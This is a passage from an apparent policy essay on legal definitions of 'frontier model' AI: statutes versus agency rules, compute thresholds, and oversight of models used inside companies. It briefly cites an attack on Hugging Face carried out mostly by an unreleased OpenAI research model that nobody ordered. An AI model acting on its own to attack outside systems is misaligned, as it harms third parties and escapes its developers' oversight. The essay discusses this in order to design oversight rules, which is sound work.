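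*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that an agency's definition has less democratic legitimacy than a statute and is easier to challenge in court, especially since American courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. The paper suggests that Congress could set a broad definition and let an agency fill in the details. The agency would need the power to lower thresholds as well as raise them, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not give it.

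Rules on use don't require ranking models. The Take It Down Act, Sexton's example, makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent, whichever tool someone used to make them. Heim and Koessler also want rules on discrimination in hiring, education and public services to apply regardless of compute. Such rules are the best response to harms from ordinary models, but they depend on finding someone who used a system unlawfully, so they are much less suited to an attack that nobody ordered.

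### Models used inside a company

The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Any definition based on users, sales or public leaderboards would have missed that model. Compute thresholds are better at covering unreleased models, because a model can cross one during training, long before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

The duties that come with a classification can still depend on whether the model is released. California requires only large developers to tell the state about risks from internal use, so a small company could use a frontier model in its own research for a year and have to report only critical incidents. If the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the company would not have to report even those, however capable the model was.

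Rules tied to the developer deal best with models used internally before release, since they can cover everything a company does with its models. Inspectors would need access to records of what the company's AI agents did and which systems they could reach. The company would also have to test a model before giving its own staff and agents wide access to it, because a test shortly before public release may come months too late.

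Internal use will matter more if AI takes over a larger share of AI research. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating that work. A company whose research was fully automated might prefer to keep its best model to itself and release only weaker ones.
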